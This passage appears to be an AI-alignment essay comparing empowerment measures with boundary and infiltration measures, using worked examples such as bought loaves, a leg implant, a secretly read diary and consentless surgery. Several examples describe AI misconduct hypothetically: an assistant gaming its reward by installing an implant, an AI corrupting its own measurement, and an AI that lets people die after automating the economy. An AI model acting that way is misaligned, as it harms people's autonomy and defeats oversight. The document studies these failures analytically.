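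Sometimes empowerment and infiltration change together. Suppose the woman is about to leave the room with four exits when the machine outside tosses its coin. If it lands heads, the machine pumps in the sedative and she falls asleep before she can leave. Infiltration is 1 bit, as before. Her empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, because half the time her choice of door makes no difference. The loss equals the infiltration only because there are four exits. With sixteen, the sedative would reduce her empowerment by 2 bits, but infiltration would still be 1 bit.

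Critch has come closest to joining the two ideas. In a 2022 plan quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a guide to work on the subject, he writes that attempts to minimise side effects "can often be more specifically operationalized as respecting boundaries". He also argues that an AI should not interfere with people's thinking about whether to correct it, and describes this as respecting a boundary around their ability to decide. Turner reached nearly the same requirement through non-obstruction. But neither of Critch's remarks is about empowerment, and no one seems to have published a proof that preserving options and respecting boundaries are equivalent, or that they aren't, though the published definitions are precise enough to work out an answer.

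### Two formulas and four flows

For a single step, the formulas are

$$\text{Empowerment}=\max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t;\,S_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

$$\text{Infiltration}=I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

In both empowerment and infiltration, A stands for a person's actions. Empowerment measures how much information can flow from her actions to the later state of the world, S. Infiltration measures how much information flows from the environment, E, to her interior, V, and her next actions without passing through her perceptions, P. Her actions are therefore at the start of the first channel and the end of the second. Empowerment is also a maximum over everything she could do, while infiltration depends on how she and her surroundings are likely to behave.

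*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions, and proves that it equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. When Alice and Bob play poker, each player's moves are what the other observes, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. The theorem does not link empowerment to infiltration, which is influence that bypasses observation. In this model, observations are the only way to influence an agent, so infiltration is always zero. The theorem covers only influence through what an agent sees and hears, which boundary rules generally allow.

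Putting these definitions together gives four flows of information:

| Direction | Through her senses or actions | Bypassing them |
|---|---|---|
| From the world to her | Plasticity | Infiltration |
| From her to the world | Empowerment | Exfiltration |

Empowerment measures how much can flow along a permitted route, while infiltration and exfiltration measure how much actually flows along the other routes. There is no general reason for the two kinds of measure to agree, just as you can't learn whether somebody has broken a window by measuring the front door.

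### Three loaves and an implant

Suppose a shop has four different loaves left, and the next shopper has to take one home. She has 2 bits of empowerment. An AI then buys three of the loaves for its user. She can now take only the fourth, so her empowerment falls to 0 bits. (If going home without bread counts as an outcome, it falls from 2.32 bits to 1.) Infiltration is 0 bits throughout, because the nearly empty shelf affects her thoughts only when she sees it.

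Suppose a woman in the room with four exits has an implant that controls her legs. An AI generates a random signal with four equally likely values, and one step later the implant walks her to the matching door. Nothing she was thinking, doing or perceiving predicted the signal, but the door she walks to reveals it completely, so infiltration is 2 bits. Her empowerment is also 2 bits, the same as before she had the implant, because each door still leads to its own room and the formula doesn't depend on who picks the door. Abel and colleagues quote Capdepuy, who made this point about empowerment in general: "The actual controller of the agent is not considered."

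Effective empowerment may do even worse. If the state description includes the AI's signal, her action is already certain, so her effective empowerment is 0, as it should be. If the description omits the signal, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If she used to take the north door seven times in ten, which gave her 1.36 bits, an assistant rewarded for this measure would then gain 0.64 bits by installing the implant.

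This kind of error also arises when researchers try to identify agents. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) divides a small simulated world into inside, boundary and outside, and computes empowerment in the same model. In one test, a schedule fixed from outside drove the changes. Wrongly treating the schedule as the agent's own choice gave 1 bit of empowerment, while treating it as external gave 0. Tsiokos uses empowerment to measure control and other measures to test whether an agent persists, because something can persist without controlling anything. The paper is about identifying agents, not how to treat them, but its method also separates an agent's integrity from its influence.

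The examples of the loaves and the implant show that preserving options and respecting boundaries are different aims. An AI can remove all of somebody's options in some matter without infiltration, and it can take over somebody's actions without reducing her empowerment.

### Surgery, a diary, an empty house and a rescue

Suppose a tumour will leave a woman with a choice of two jobs next year, which is 1 bit of empowerment, and an operation would give her a choice of four, which is 2 bits. The operation adds 1 bit whether or not she agrees to it, so a robot surgeon that maximised her empowerment would have no reason to ask for her consent.

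Infiltration doesn't measure consent either. As with the injections in the previous section, it is about 0 bits for any operation that a patient knows is coming, whether or not she has agreed to it. It is 1 bit if a robot tosses a coin to choose between tonight and tomorrow, then operates without her knowledge while she sleeps. It is also 1 bit if she agrees to an operation on one of two nights and the surgeon tosses the coin without telling her. Critch therefore relies on the patient's decision rule, and treats a crossing as harmless if that rule led her to allow it. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* adds that consent does not excuse every crossing, but gives no rule for deciding which ones it excuses.

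Suppose the woman's diary records which of the four jobs she means to take, outsiders think all four equally likely, and a robot secretly reads the entry. Exfiltration is 2 bits and infiltration is 0. Her empowerment hasn't changed, because she can still take any of the jobs. It may fall later, for example if the robot tells an employer that nobody else needs to make her an offer, but an option measure would register only that later loss. Some accounts of boundaries would also miss the reading. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation as infiltration and treats exfiltration as a related matter of privacy. And if designers classify the diary as part of the environment rather than as part of her inside, the reading only moves information within the environment, so exfiltration is 0 too.

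The same question of classification arises if a robot lets itself into her empty house, sits in the kitchen for an hour with its cameras off, and leaves everything as it was. Most people would object, although she has lost no options. If the house counts as inside her boundary and the robot tossed a coin to decide whether to enter, infiltration is 1 bit.

Finally, suppose the woman falls into a canal and a robot on the bank doesn't throw her a rope. As with the trapped bystander whom an assistant left alone, the size of her loss depends on the baseline. Her loss is zero if the baseline is a robot that is switched off, but as large as it can be if the baseline is a robot that always throws the rope.

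| Case | Change in her empowerment, in bits | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI buys three of the four loaves | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| An implant picks her door at random | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Surgery with consent, at a known time | +1 | about 0 | 0 |
| Surgery without consent, on a night chosen by coin toss | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| A robot secretly reads her diary | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A robot enters her empty house on a coin toss | 0 | 1 | 0 |
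| A robot doesn't throw the rope | 0, compared with a robot that is off | 0 | 0 |

The figures in the table treat the diary and the house as part of her inside.

An AI that has to *defend* boundaries has more reason to rescue people than one that only has to *respect* them. Critch's formula covers every leak from the environment, whoever caused it, so an AI that had to keep everybody's infiltration low would have a reason to stop a murderer or a virus. An AI that only had to avoid causing infiltration would not. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad's favourite target was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". On his account, this could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the Markov blanket. An option measure would treat these deaths alike, since a person who dies of cancer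 loses as many options as one who dies of plague.

Defending boundaries also brings back trade-offs. If an AI must minimise the total number of violations, it may break into one house to prevent break-ins at two others. The compilation's author considered such a rule and disliked how close it came to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total result.

### Starting the channel inside the person

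Since empowerment misses the implant because its channel starts at her actions, an obvious repair is to start the channel further back, at what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define such a quantity, which they call goal revelation:

$$\text{Rev}(s)=I(G;\,\xi\mid s)$$

G is the person's goal, and ξ is the series of states that follows. If she is equally likely to want any of the four rooms and can walk to the one she wants, goal revelation is 2 bits. With the implant it is 0, because her legs no longer respond to her goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment, so the implant produces the largest possible gap between the two in this example.

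The repaired measure even detects an implant that infiltration misses. If the AI's signal always sends her to the north door, the signal has no uncertainty, so infiltration is 0 bits. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, but her goal revelation is 0.

It doesn't change the verdict on the loaves. A shopper who might want any of the four kinds has 2 bits of goal revelation before the AI's purchase and 0 afterwards. The shopper's bread and the woman's legs count equally, because in both cases something has stopped the person's wishes from affecting the result.

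The measure also depends on how strongly a person's goal is linked to the result, whether or not it is the result she wanted. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, there are two goals and the controls work 90% of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody rewires the controls so that each goal produces the other's result, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants. Infiltration would not change either, because the rewiring takes place outside her. Individual power would change, because it depends on whether she attains each goal.

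A designer could partly check for both problems from records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation is at least

$$p\,\big(\log_2 p-\log_2 q\big)+(1-p)\,\big(\log_2(1-p)-\log_2(1-q)\big)$$

where p is how often people get what they are after and q is how often they would get it by chance. Suppose shoppers always take home one of four loaves and get the kind they want 90% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Goal revelation is then at least 1.37 bits. With an implant choosing at random, the success rate is 25% and the guaranteed minimum is 0. If somebody has swapped all the labels and shoppers never get what they want, the minimum is 0.42 bits, so a designer also has to check that p is higher than q. The calculation requires a record of what people wanted, which means that somebody has to ask them. The researchers recommend using it to monitor an AI and not to train one,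 because an AI rewarded on its own measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

If the channel starts further in, at her goals, an implant can act on the goals themselves. Suppose the AI's signal sets which room she *wants* to be in, and she then walks there freely. Goal revelation is 2 bits, because her goal determines where she ends up. Infiltration is also 2 bits, because the signal changed her internal state without passing through her senses. An AI can also change people's wishes by ordinary persuasion, which neither measure detects.

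The repair could also reward spying. A scanner that read her goal from her brain and displayed it on a screen in the street would create 2 bits of mutual information between her goal and the later state of the world, even if she never moved. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the goal affects the world only through her actions. Without that assumption, the measure would count the exfiltration of her goal as her control over the world.

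### Counting only what is hers

A second repair is to ignore options over things that don't belong to the person. Until the shopper pays, the loaves belong to the baker, so an AI that buys three of them takes nothing from her. If it takes three loaves out of her bag on the way home, it takes her property. Her ordinary empowerment falls by 2 bits in both cases, if it is measured by which loaf she can eat that evening.

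By itself, this repair does not detect the implant, because each movement of her legs still has its own effect on where her body ends up. Combined with a channel that starts at her goal, it detects the implant and permits the purchase. Her control over her own body and belongings is the closest an option measure comes to a boundary, but the match is incomplete. The robot in the empty kitchen has not reduced her control over anything she owns. Reading the diary reduces her control only if the description of the state includes who knows the diary's contents. In that case, the robot has removed her choice between telling people her plans and keeping them secret, which was worth 1 bit.

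Somebody has to decide what belongs to whom before an AI can apply this rule. Computer security offers a possible model for this decision. Mark Miller, whose work *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes, has worked on systems in which a program can read or change only the resources it has permission to use. The compilation describes a person's boundary in similar terms, as the things only that person can observe and the things only that person can control. An administrator can write a list of permissions for a computer, but writing one for a town would mean settling who may use each footpath, well and parking space.

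The case of the workshop key would also depend on the list. An option measure protected the next worker without one. Under the list, the robot that carries off the key has taken nothing from her unless she has a listed right to use it, because the key belongs to the workshop.

### Counting losses, or setting a floor

The remaining repairs change how an AI adds up people's options, without referring to ownership. One is to count losses but not gains, as the no-negative-change version of considerate reinforcement learning does with expected reward. The user's gain from three loaves then no longer makes up for the shopper's loss. But the rule permits the implant, the diary, the empty house and the unwanted surgery, because none of them reduces anyone's empowerment.

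Counting only losses is far too strict a rule for shops. Buying one loaf out of four lowers the next shopper's empowerment from 2 bits to 1.58, so an AI that had to avoid every loss couldn't buy bread at all. The rule's baseline also contains an implicit decision about property. Comparing the shopper's options with those she would have if the shelf were full treats her as entitled to find four loaves there, although she has no more claim to them than the AI's user does.

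The alternative is to set a floor under each person's options. With a floor of 1 bit, the AI may buy two of the four loaves but not three, which is close to how considerate people shop when supplies are short. The floor doesn't prevent the implant, and it gives little protection to people with many options, since somebody with 10 bits could lose 9 to theft without falling below it. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate protects a person's last bit in a similar way, at least against gains to small groups. But a single bit might be the choice of which shoe to put on first. If the floor is to guarantee choices that matter, such as where a person sleeps or who may touch her, somebody has to list those choices, and the list will closely resemble a list of what belongs to her.

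A floor can also require something that respect for boundaries does not. An AI that must keep everyone above the floor has to throw the rope to the woman in the canal, though it could walk past her if it only had to avoid pushing anyone below the floor.

### What the existing methods do

The methods from earlier sections were not designed with boundaries in mind, and they handle the same cases differently. The last row of the table adds a rule that an AI may not cause infiltration.

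| Method | One person gains and another loses | The AI fails to help | Consent | Entry without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate rewards | The caring coefficients set the exchange rate, unless the designers ignore gains | Costs the AI reward, unless the designers ignore gains | Counts only if her reward function includes it | Counts only if her reward function includes it |
| Joint empowerment | A bit for one person cancels a bit for another | Lowers the AI's score | No effect | No effect |
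| Aggregate power | Allowed, but losses to the least powerful count most | Counts the same as causing the loss | Counts only if one of her possible goals depends on it | Counts only if one of her possible goals depends on it |
| Non-obstruction | Forbidden, if the condition covers both people | Allowed, because the baseline is an AI that is off | Protected, if the set includes the goal of being left alone | Protected, if the set includes the goal of keeping others out |
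| Limit on infiltration | Lost options don't count, and gains can't excuse a breach | Allowed | A warning has the same effect | Forbidden, if she couldn't have predicted it |

Considerate rewards can protect almost anything designers remember to include, as the 20 points for the trampled garden did. Yang and colleagues' joint empowerment is the least sensitive to boundaries because it measures only influence.

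Maximizing aggregate power may even require crossing a boundary. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to divide resources equally when each extra unit adds the same number of bits of power, which they think plausible for money that buys other people's help. Suppose Ana has 4 bits of power from her savings and Ben has none. With an inequality aversion ξ of 1, their combined score is −0.09 bits. If the robot moves half of Ana's money to Ben, each has 2 bits and the score rises to 1 bit. The formula gives the same answer whether the money is unclaimed or in Ana's bank account. Their measure of what a person can attain depends only on the probabilities of what will happen, so it doesn't distinguish taking a loaf from failing to provide one.

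Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer, because they expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. People plan better when they can rely on keeping what they have saved, so a robot that looked far enough ahead might leave Ana's account alone, but her property would be safe only as long as the norm was useful enough.

Non-obstruction does best on consent. Suppose a woman may want her tumour removed or may want nobody to cut her open, and the robot doesn't know which. A robot that always operates fails the test, because if she doesn't want surgery, she is worse off than if the robot were switched off. A robot that asks and then does as she says passes in both cases. It has to respect her consent in order to protect both possible goals, because it can learn which one she has only from her answer. If she might also want to keep strangers out of her house, the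 condition would protect the empty kitchen in the same way. If the condition covered everybody's goals, however, an AI could hardly even buy a loaf of bread, and limiting it to goals about people's own affairs would again require designers to know what belongs to whom.

### Harm through lawful competition

Boundary rules seem to permit a great deal of harm, since an AI can take every loaf of bread in town without infiltration. Yang and colleagues describe a less drastic version, in which a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the best times, making it harder for everyone else to work together. The assistant doesn't break into anything and may be within its rights each time. A reader of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined the extreme case, in which an AI respects people's boundaries throughout but automates the whole economy, waits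 until they have forgotten how to run it, then stops maintaining the machines and watches everyone die.

The compilation's author replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a form of theft. That works for an AI that made such a promise, but the one in the story need not have made one. Supporters of boundaries can also add a separate list of necessities, as davidad and Lakin propose for clean air and water. A long enough list would require an AI to keep people supplied with food, housing and work. But requiring that people be able to obtain these things amounts to preserving their options.

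Option measures do register this kind of harm. Suppose a town has 64 flats to let, which gives a newcomer 6 bits of choice. An AI rents 63 of them at the asking price, and the newcomer's choice falls to 0 bits. But it would also fall to 0 if 63 families had rented one flat each, so a count of the newcomer's remaining options can't distinguish hoarding from ordinary renting in a crowded town. Checking each transaction separately doesn't help either, because the first flat the AI rents reduces the newcomer's choice by only 0.02 bits.

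So the objection is right that boundary rules are not enough, but it doesn't show that option measures should replace them. People tolerate competition between shoppers partly because no shopper can eat more than a few loaves, whereas an AI might buy for a million users. A limit on the AI's total effect addresses this difference in scale better than a ban on causing any loss. For example, a floor of 3 bits would require the AI to leave eight flats for newcomers.

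The most promising approach is probably to use both ideas. Boundaries would limit the means an AI may use, and a floor would limit how few options it may leave each person. Together they would forbid the implant, the secret reading and the purchase of the third loaf, but allow the AI to buy two. But if the shelves are empty, one person has no food and the only loaf left is in somebody else's bag, an AI with a duty to keep everyone above the floor cannot obey both rules, so the designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.
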